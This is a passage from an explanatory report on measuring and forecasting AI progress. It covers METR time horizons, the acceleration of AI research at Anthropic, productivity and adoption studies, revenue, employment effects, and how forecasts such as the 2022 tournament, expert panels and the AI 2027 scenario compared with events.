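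Some researchers have doubted that the trend is exponential. In early 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to METR's data and found that its midpoint had already passed. They wanted to show that the extrapolations were fragile, which was a fair point. But S-curves fitted early tend to put the midpoint near the present, and the time horizon has kept lengthening since. The data are better evidence against an imminent plateau than for any particular time horizon two years from now.

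A more serious objection is that METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a way of checking the answer, while much ordinary work has neither. In March 2026, METR had maintainers of software projects review AI-written code that had passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests. According to METR's *Notes*, the maintainers would have rejected about half of it.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are much shorter than METR's and are growing more slowly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a rough check, because it estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks on their own, grouped by how long each task would take a person. The last two rows below show the horizons found by drawing METR's kind of curve through the two published success rates for each month.

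| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

Naam is right about the level, since OpenAI's agents in October had a 50% horizon about a seventh as long as the one METR measured for Mythos in the spring. Whether growth is slower depends on the success rate used. At 50%, the horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, but at 80% it barely grew. The 80% figures are less certain because they lie outside the range of task lengths that OpenAI reported. If they are roughly right, agents have become much more likely to finish long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

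Success depended as much on the kind of work as on its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

### Pretraining loss

A language model first learns by predicting the next piece of text, called a token, across a huge collection of documents. Developers call this stage pretraining. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen:

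loss = −average of ln(p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. Some people quote the perplexity instead, which is exp(loss), or 4 in this example.

Loss doesn't have the usual ceiling, because a better model can nearly always predict slightly better. In November 2026, OpenAI published several years of loss measurements on unseen internal code. METR used these measurements in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

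The same record also shows that loss alone is a poor guide to capability. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 was far more capable, mostly because of training after pretraining and its ability to reason at length.

Comparisons between companies are harder still, since models divide text into tokens differently and companies use different test text. OpenAI acknowledges that its set of test text was small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the recent acceleration comes partly from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out. Nobody can reliably predict which new skills a given fall in loss will bring.

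### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Capability scores measure what AI research has already produced. Forecasters also want to know whether AI is speeding up that research, since a lasting feedback loop would change the trend. The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5.

METR's staff had access to Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, code statistics, and the company's spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

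The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. By this measure, scores for the company's best models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's models gained about as much on the index in one year as they had in the previous two years. METR was confident that the speedup did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training.

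Overall, most of the METR staff on the project thought that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the historical rate on well-specified tasks, and they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the 1.5 to 2.8 interval because it allows for the index being a misleading measure of progress, as well as for statistical error in the two slopes.

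METR says the estimate could be wrong in either direction. It could be too low because some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and because growth on the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world impact. It could be too high because the index favors tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. The ratio of slopes also depends on the index's arbitrary units. Progress has sped up by less than 1.9 times if a point at 170 represents less real improvement than a point at 140, and by more than 1.9 times if it represents more.

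METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, which would mean that AI alone had multiplied the pace by 1.7 or 1.8. Other causes probably played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025. Employees told METR that the gains came mainly from people working with AI and less from AI working alone. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

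Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to remove nonpublic information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

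Outside access can add detail that public reports leave out, as an earlier disclosure shows. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had greatly sped up its research but had not doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report, in which the central estimate was a factor of just under 2 and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in either, but Anthropic's safety policy treats an AI-driven doubling of progress as a threshold.

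Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's staff hadn't expected to find a large acceleration, which makes wishful thinking a less likely explanation for the finding. Several forecasters moved their dates earlier after reading METR's report. The report is strong evidence that progress on checkable tasks sped up at one company, and weaker evidence about the cause, because the public has to take METR's word for most of it.

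### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, on average, as they would have been without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. The figure came from interviews and informal polls on Slack, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

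METR treated these reports as very weak evidence. Employees can't observe how long their work would have taken without AI, and those who answer an informal poll may be the most enthusiastic users. METR had criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people give poorly calibrated answers to such questions.

Questions about productivity are also ambiguous. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR distinguished how much more value people produced with AI from how much longer the same tasks would have taken without it. For example, a researcher might use AI to spend an hour building an interactive data display that might have taken two days by hand. The speedup is large, but the extra value may be small because the researcher would never have spent two days on it.

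A factor of 12 for individuals is consistent with a factor of 2 for the company. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much faster algorithms must improve to double total progress. Models improve through more training compute and better algorithms. If the two contributed equally in the past and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast. If algorithms contributed two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

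Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that the rate of discovery depends equally on labor and on experiments, so it rises with the square root of labor. Tripling the rate then takes nine times as much labor. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises the requirement further. Cotra puts the required labor speedup at about 10.

That is close to the employees' 12, but the match may be a coincidence. Tripling the rate takes 4.8 times as much labor if the exponent on labor is 0.7 instead of 0.5, and 39 times as much if it is 0.3. Nobody knows the exponent well enough to use either the employees' answers or METR's estimate to check the other.

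OpenAI asked its researchers a more concrete question, which was what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Someone indifferent between losing the agents and losing 40% of the team thinks that 60 people with agents are worth about 100 without them, which implies that agents multiply each person's contribution by about 1.7. The company is different and the question is hypothetical, but a researcher who believed in a factor of 12 should have been willing to give up far more.

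Counts of code give larger numbers and are even harder to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that if each line was as good as before, the increase still implies researchers were more than twice as productive, though some colleagues disagreed with the assumptions. By the third quarter, according to Infobae's account of Anthropic's securities filing, the figure had passed 45 times the 2024 level. Research output can't plausibly have risen more than fivefold in a quarter, so code volume had stopped being a useful guide to it.

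### Experiments with and without AI

Experiments can measure AI's effect on work without relying on people's impressions. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer).

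The trial tested early-2025 tools on developers who needed little help with their own code, so its results don't show how much AI speeds up programmers now. But the gap of about 40 percentage points between the speedup the developers perceived and the measured effect is still a good reason to distrust any productivity survey, including the one at Anthropic.

METR's follow-up, reported in its February 2026 progress report, suggested that AI now sped developers up. Developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included a slight slowdown. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, which is one reason METR thinks the data understate the speedup.

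When people won't work without AI, researchers can compare two AI models instead. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had eight hours to make the same training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. Since everyone had the same task, nobody could hold back tasks that suited AI. But a script's running time is easy to measure and improve step by step, and the pilot estimates only the gain from one model to the next, not the gain over working without AI.

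A different test found much smaller gains when models worked without people. Volunteers compete to train a small language model called NanoGPT as fast as possible, and METR estimated that each 1% improvement had taken them about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve the record. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while two older models made no improvement. Beyond a budget of $3,300 at most, the same money bought more improvement from a person. The test was hard because the models started from the project's 78th record, which was already highly optimized. Newer models may do better.

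### How many people and firms use AI

Surveys of AI adoption disagree by a factor of nearly ten, mostly because they count different things. In the autumn of 2025, the US Census Bureau found that about 10% of American firms had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. When it started asking about use in any business function, the figure rose to about 17%. Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and reported in early 2026 that about 70% of firms used AI. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 88% of respondents worked for organizations that used AI regularly in at least one function.

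Most firms are tiny, which explains much of the difference. In a hypothetical economy, 90 firms have 5 employees each and 10 firms have 500 each. If 10% of the small firms and 60% of the large ones use AI, then 15% of firms use it, but those firms employ 56% of the workforce. The Census Bureau's figure is close to a share of firms. McKinsey's respondents come disproportionately from large companies, and a firm with thousands of employees almost always has someone using AI.

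Individuals often use AI when their employers haven't bought any. Bick, Blandin and Deming found that 55% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2025, up from 45% a year earlier. Use at work rose more slowly, from 33% to 37%. Surveys of workers are therefore a better guide than company purchases to how many workers use AI, but none of these surveys measures how many companies have changed their operations.

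The same researchers estimated that workers spent 5.7% of all working hours using generative AI in August 2025, up from 4.1% in November 2024. That share grew by about 40% in nine months, much faster than the number of users. The estimates rely on people remembering how they spent their time, and someone who leaves an agent running while doing something else may not know what to report.

These surveys predate the models of 2026, so they probably understate current use. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of AI in October 2026 would have cost $2,400 at the prices the company charges outside customers, 62% more than in September. For the heaviest-using tenth of researchers, the figure was at least $23,000 a day. Few other workplaces can use nearly as much AI, since OpenAI's researchers don't pay those prices and have strong reasons to experiment.

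### What customers pay

Revenue is harder to exaggerate than a survey answer because customers have to pay. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, adds up the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. The total grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024, 4.7 in 2025, and an annualized 8 in early 2026.

That apparent acceleration in total revenue can occur without any company's growth rate rising. OpenAI's revenue has been growing by a factor of 3 to 4 a year and Anthropic's by a factor of about 10. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 90 and grows 3.5-fold each year, while another starts with 10 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows by a factor of 4.2 in the first year, 5.1 in the second and 6.6 in the third. The combined growth rate rises only because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year. Todd therefore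 thinks the important question is whether Anthropic can keep growing at its current rate now that it is large.

Revenue measures what buyers expect to gain from AI as much as what they actually gain. A company may buy subscriptions that few employees use, and a startup may pay for AI with investors' money. Revenue can also understate AI's value, as Todd notes, because competition from free models may keep prices well below what the service is worth to customers.

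### Productivity and employment

Workers in the survey by Bick and colleagues reported that generative AI saved them time equal to 1.6% of all working hours in August 2025. The researchers calculate that if workers used that time to produce more, labor productivity would have been up to 1.3% higher than before ChatGPT. This estimate relies on workers' own reports of time saved, the kind of report that developers in METR's study got wrong.

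By contrast, more than 80% of the executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three. Both surveys could be right if workers keep some of the saved time for themselves, or if gains of about 1% are too small for an executive to notice.

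National productivity statistics can't yet show whether AI has raised productivity. A 1% gain over three years is smaller than the usual year-to-year variation, and firms still reorganizing to use AI may show a temporary dip, the early part of the productivity J-curve.

The strongest sign that AI is affecting jobs concerns young workers. Using payroll records covering millions of Americans, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2025 that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations were largely unaffected. The comparison controls for shocks that hit a whole firm. But the decline began in late 2022, when hardly anyone was using generative AI at work and technology companies were cutting back after a hiring boom and a rise in interest rates. Those pressures may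 have fallen hardest on young programmers, who are also among the workers most exposed to AI.

Other studies found little or no effect. Yale's Budget Lab reported in October 2025 that the mix of occupations in the American workforce wasn't changing much faster than it had when computers and the internet spread. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records and found no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours through 2024. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than about 1%.

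These results conflict less than they seem. If young workers in exposed occupations make up 2% of the workforce, a 13% fall in their employment lowers total employment by about a quarter of a percent, which a study of the whole economy would miss. The Danish results cover the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, so they can't rule out effects from agents that can do a day's work. Together, the evidence suggests that there was no large general loss of jobs by late 2025, but employment may still have fallen among young workers in exposed occupations.

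### Which steps from capability to effect have good measurements

Researchers have measured the first step, from new models to higher test scores, repeatedly and in several independent ways. The Epoch index, the time horizon and pretraining loss all indicate fast progress in 2026, although training models for checkable tasks may improve their results on both of the first two. There is much less evidence about the step from test scores to real work. In Epoch's trial, OpenAI's task records and METR's review of rejected code, models did worse on real work than the benchmarks suggest. However, each source covers only one kind of workplace, and only OpenAI has published a series long enough to show a trend.

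Only one detailed investigation has examined whether better tools lead to faster research. It covers a single company, and most of the evidence has been removed from it. Adoption is easy to measure once a survey defines it. Intensity of use is harder to measure, but it is the most important quantity for forecasting economic effects.

The weakest step is estimating output from use. As a rough rule, the gain in output equals the share of working time spent with AI multiplied by the proportion of that time it saves. Based on the American workers' answers, these are 5.7% and about 28%, which gives the 1.6% above. If use grew fourfold and the time saved per hour stayed the same, the gain would be 6.4%. If workers overestimate the time saved as badly as METR's developers did, the gain could be zero or negative at either level of use. Better benchmark scores wouldn't narrow that range, but employers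 could narrow it by giving AI tools to randomly chosen teams first and comparing what the teams produce. This becomes harder to arrange as more workers refuse to work without the tools.

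## How forecasts about AI have compared with events

Enough forecasts about AI can now be checked to give a rough idea of how well people predict its progress. Most from the past few years underestimated how fast AI's capabilities would improve. The best-known predictions of the 2010s, about driverless cars and radiologists, greatly overestimated how much would change.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people, some of them superforecasters and others experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear weapons. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group assigned to advances AI later made.

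| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.95 and experts 0.84, both very poor. But the four results are almost a single test, because they all depended on how fast language models improved after 2022, and anyone who misjudged that was likely to do badly on all four.

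The same superforecasters and experts overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tons that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 tons and experts 600,000.

The experts therefore expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology, so their better AI forecasts don't show that they could tell a fast-moving field from a slow one. Across all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

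Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, because some of the individual errors canceled out, but it still didn't beat the rule that extended the trend.

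The tournament's organizers also hoped to learn whose views on long-run dangers deserved more trust, but they found almost no correlation between accuracy on the settled questions and beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Superforecasters did poorly on the AI benchmark questions and experts did better, but that is little reason to trust the experts' long-run risk estimates more. The next large set of questions comes due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

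### Predicting 2025

People who follow AI closely did better over a shorter period. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, most of them early in their careers in AI, forecast how far AI would progress by the end of the year. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts for 2025 with the outcomes.

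| Quantity | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, human baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
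| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, though two were easier than they look. Around the time of the survey, OpenAI's o3 model raised the SWE-bench score to 72% and the FrontierMath score to 24%, and some respondents could take those results into account. People who expected human-level AI soon forecast the year's developments about as accurately as people who expected it later.

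The revenue forecasts were the furthest off, only partly because the survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure. Actual revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, and many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling would have brought it to $19.2 billion, but it grew 4.8-fold, to about $31 billion. So people who were unusually optimistic about AI still expected its developers to earn about half of what they did.

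*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Todd's own projections from March 2025 were also too slow. For the most part, only the heads of AI companies had expected too much. When they said something would happen in six months, it tended to take six to 18.

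That is a good record for people with products to sell, but progress was unusually fast in that period. Taking up to three times as long as predicted also matters much more in longer forecasts. The same factor could turn a five-year prediction into a fifteen-year one, and 18 months of evidence can't show whether it would.

The State of AI Report, an annual review, provides a longer record. Each edition makes about ten predictions for the following year and grades the previous year's. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. The fully correct share, 48%, is close to the results for older technology forecasts, even though most of those were made at least ten years ahead. The reviewers grade their own predictions, but they publish every grade.

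### A standing panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025 to produce forecasts that it could check regularly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of leading AI companies and policy specialists. The experts, superforecasters and members of the public answer a survey every month. For most quantities, they give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentile forecasts, and they explain their reasoning in writing.

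About half of the total variation in the forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty, and the other half came from disagreement between experts. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar answers on average, so the disagreement was mostly within professions.

One question drew heavy criticism. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked which description panelists would then choose as the best match. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do about half of freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots in some homes could make coffee and load a dishwasher. Critics objected that people who expected less progress had no suitable option. One of the researchers replied that "slow" would still be their best match, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached that level.

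A second objection was that the first version of the report presented the answers as probabilities, when experts had been asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" and 28% to choose "slow". These figures don't show how likely the experts thought either outcome was, because someone who expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" could still be sure that progress wouldn't be rapid. The institute accepted the point and changed the wording.

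Several of the panel's forecasts of particular results have already proved too low. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader pointed out that earlier models had solved three between them, though no single model had solved more than one. AI's abilities therefore improved less than the scores suggest, but the median expert had still expected a score of 33% to take five years.

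The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the survey of April and May 2026, the median expert expected the best 80% time horizon measured by METR to be 3.4 hours at the end of the year, up from 1.5. METR published its result for the Mythos preview, 3 hours and 6 minutes, before the survey closed.

Experts have raised their expectations only a little in response to higher benchmark scores. The panel rates AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 in the summer of 2025 to 8.06 in the spring of 2026, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Such a small increase can be reasonable, since higher scores don't establish how much people will use AI.

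AI researchers more generally have moved their dates much further. Surveys of people who publish at the main AI conferences have asked when high-level machine intelligence will have a 50% chance of existing. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the answers as 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. The expected wait therefore shrank from 45 years to 18. The date for automating every occupation was still 2098, so most of the puzzling gap between the two questions remained.

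### The Riemann hypothesis

The panel's biggest surprise so far came in mathematics. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to each of seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. The median expert on the panel estimated a 10% chance that AI would solve another, or substantially help to solve it, by 2027, rising to 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2040 below 30%, and another quarter put it above 81%.

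In November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*.

The event came before the earliest of the panel's three dates, so the median expert's Brier scores are 0.81 for 2027, 0.64 for 2030 and 0.16 for 2040. This event alone wouldn't show that the experts were badly calibrated. But they also underestimated the programming score and the time horizon, and the 2022 forecasters underestimated AI's results at the Olympiad. Those results aren't independent, but they make bad luck a less convincing explanation.

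On the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires an AI to solve the problem independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. The median of 17 forecasts was December 2035. A proof that a mathematician and an AI found together doesn't meet the first condition, so the question is still open.

### What economists expect

The survey of economists and other groups that ran from October 2025 to February 2026 asked about AI's economic effects as well as its capabilities. In every group, including employees of AI companies, the median respondent expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but economic growth of only about 2.5% a year. The median respondent also expected the share of Americans in the labor force to fall slightly, about as much as the aging of the population would imply.

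Growth of 2.5% would still be a sizable gain over the Congressional Budget Office's long-run projection of about 1.8%. The difference of 0.7 percentage points is within the range of 0.4 to 1.3 that Filippucci and colleagues estimated for AI's contribution in the United States. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, and a difference that small will take several years of data to detect.

### The AI Futures Project changes its dates

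*AI 2027*, a scenario published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues in April 2025, has drawn more attention than any other AI forecast. In it, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research, and by early 2028 they are far more intelligent than people. The scenario splits in late 2027 into one ending where developers slow down and another where they keep racing.

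Kokotajlo already had a reputation as a forecaster. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he had written a similar story about the years up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a launch post by one of his co-authors, calls that story almost entirely correct but lists some errors. American restrictions on chip exports and AI's success at the game Diplomacy both came earlier than he had predicted, and the flood of AI propaganda he expected never arrived. This assessment isn't independent because it comes from a colleague, but anyone can compare the story with events.

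The AI Futures Project has published the history of two members' median dates for AGI, which it now defines as AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. The April 2026 dates below come from applying the shift of about a year and a half given in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| When they made the forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
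| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The move to later dates during 2025 was only partly a response to news about AI. Lifland changed his forecast partly because the group corrected its model and partly because METR had found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. In December 2025 the group released a new model that put full automation of programming about three years later than the old one had.

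In April 2026 the group moved its dates earlier again, because METR's revised tasks showed faster growth and new models had kept up with the faster trend. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his requirement for full automation of programming from an AI that could do tasks that take people three years to one that could do tasks that take them one year. He had to rely on his own judgment for this change because no benchmark could determine the requirement.

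In August, the AI Futures Project made three separate estimates of when the same milestone would arrive, based on time horizons, company revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. The three dates were close together, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The group acknowledged it might have unconsciously chosen its assumptions to confirm its existing views.

Less than three months later, METR's report on Anthropic changed the forecasts again. Everyone who wrote the November update now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They defined this as AI researchers that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of this happening before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030.

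Lifland and colleagues supported the new date with several calculations. They extended trends in research skill, automation at Anthropic and employees' reported productivity, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate for November, the median was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required the runs to match a smaller speedup in May. As in August, the agreement between these calculations is weaker support than it seems, because nearly all of them depend on data from Anthropic and an error there would shift most of them together.

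### Grading the scenario

The group has also compared the pace of events with "AI 2027", expressing the result as a percentage. At a pace of 65%, AI takes ten months to make the progress that takes six and a half months in the scenario. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace for 2025 at about 65%. It judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule, although some of those were easy.

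The scenario expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its market value reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. The time horizon was on schedule when compared with a corrected trajectory, but at 66% of the expected pace when compared with the group's original graph, which contained an error.

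The group averaged within each category first because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. If it had weighted every prediction equally, the average pace would have been 75%.

Second Thoughts objected that the grading gave too little weight to the most important part of the scenario, how much AI speeds up its own development. The group itself estimated that this speedup was only 17% of what it had predicted. One of the scenario's authors replied that nobody can observe the speedup directly. The figure was so low mainly because the group had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping researchers in April 2025.

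By August the group estimated that overall progress was at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, after dropping some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. METR's report then implied that AI was speeding up progress by an amount the scenario had not predicted until five months later. A closely related measure had been far behind schedule nine months earlier.

Other measures still lag behind the scenario. A model run consistent with the scenario put the 80% time horizon at about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Reaching that from the 3 hours measured in May would take more than five doublings in less than eight months, while METR's recent trend implies about two. Naam argues from OpenAI's records of real work that the gap is growing. The scenario can therefore look too fast or too slow depending on the measure, which a single percentage does not show.

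### From prophecy to retraction and back

Humanity dies in only one of the scenario's two endings, and not until 2030, but many newspapers treated the scenario as a prediction that the world would end on a particular date. In the winter of 2025–26, when the group moved its dates later, Inc. magazine wrote that an expert who had predicted the end of humanity in 2027 was changing his timeline, though nobody had made that prediction.

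News outlets in other countries picked up The Guardian's story. The headline of tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* is Croatian for "Is the AI apocalypse being postponed?", and HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reported in Romanian that the expert had changed his mind. Both articles noted that the new forecast didn't say when AI might destroy humanity. The new model covered only when capabilities would arrive, so this omission didn't mean that the forecasters had stopped worrying.

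Readers who knew the work well could also overreact. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog thought the predicted date had slipped by four years and lost some trust in the group's forecasting, although Kokotajlo's median estimate had moved by less than three.

The group shares some of the blame. It put a year in the scenario's title, and it took more than seven months after publication to add a note to the scenario's home page explaining that 2027 was only the most likely year. It also titled its November 2026 update with the claim that the "intelligence explosion" looks set to happen in 2027 after all, but the text is much less definite, giving a 35 to 65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a similar statement by Kokotajlo but adds that most people who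 worry about extreme AI risks still think those risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

### Driverless cars

Some of the best-known premature forecasts about AI concern self-driving cars. In 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In 2016, John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that they would provide most of its rides within five years. In 2019, Elon Musk expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year.

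Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, opened a driverless ride service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. By the spring of 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week, but in only a few American cities. Tesla began a small service in Austin that June, with an employee in each car to monitor it.

By 2012, Google's cars had driven hundreds of thousands of miles with a person ready to take over. Driving without that person requires far greater reliability. A car that needs help once every 10,000 miles would need it more than once a year, on average, for many Americans, while human drivers have a fatal accident only about once every 100 million miles. Forecasters saw how quickly the cars had learned ordinary driving and expected them to learn to handle rare situations about as quickly.

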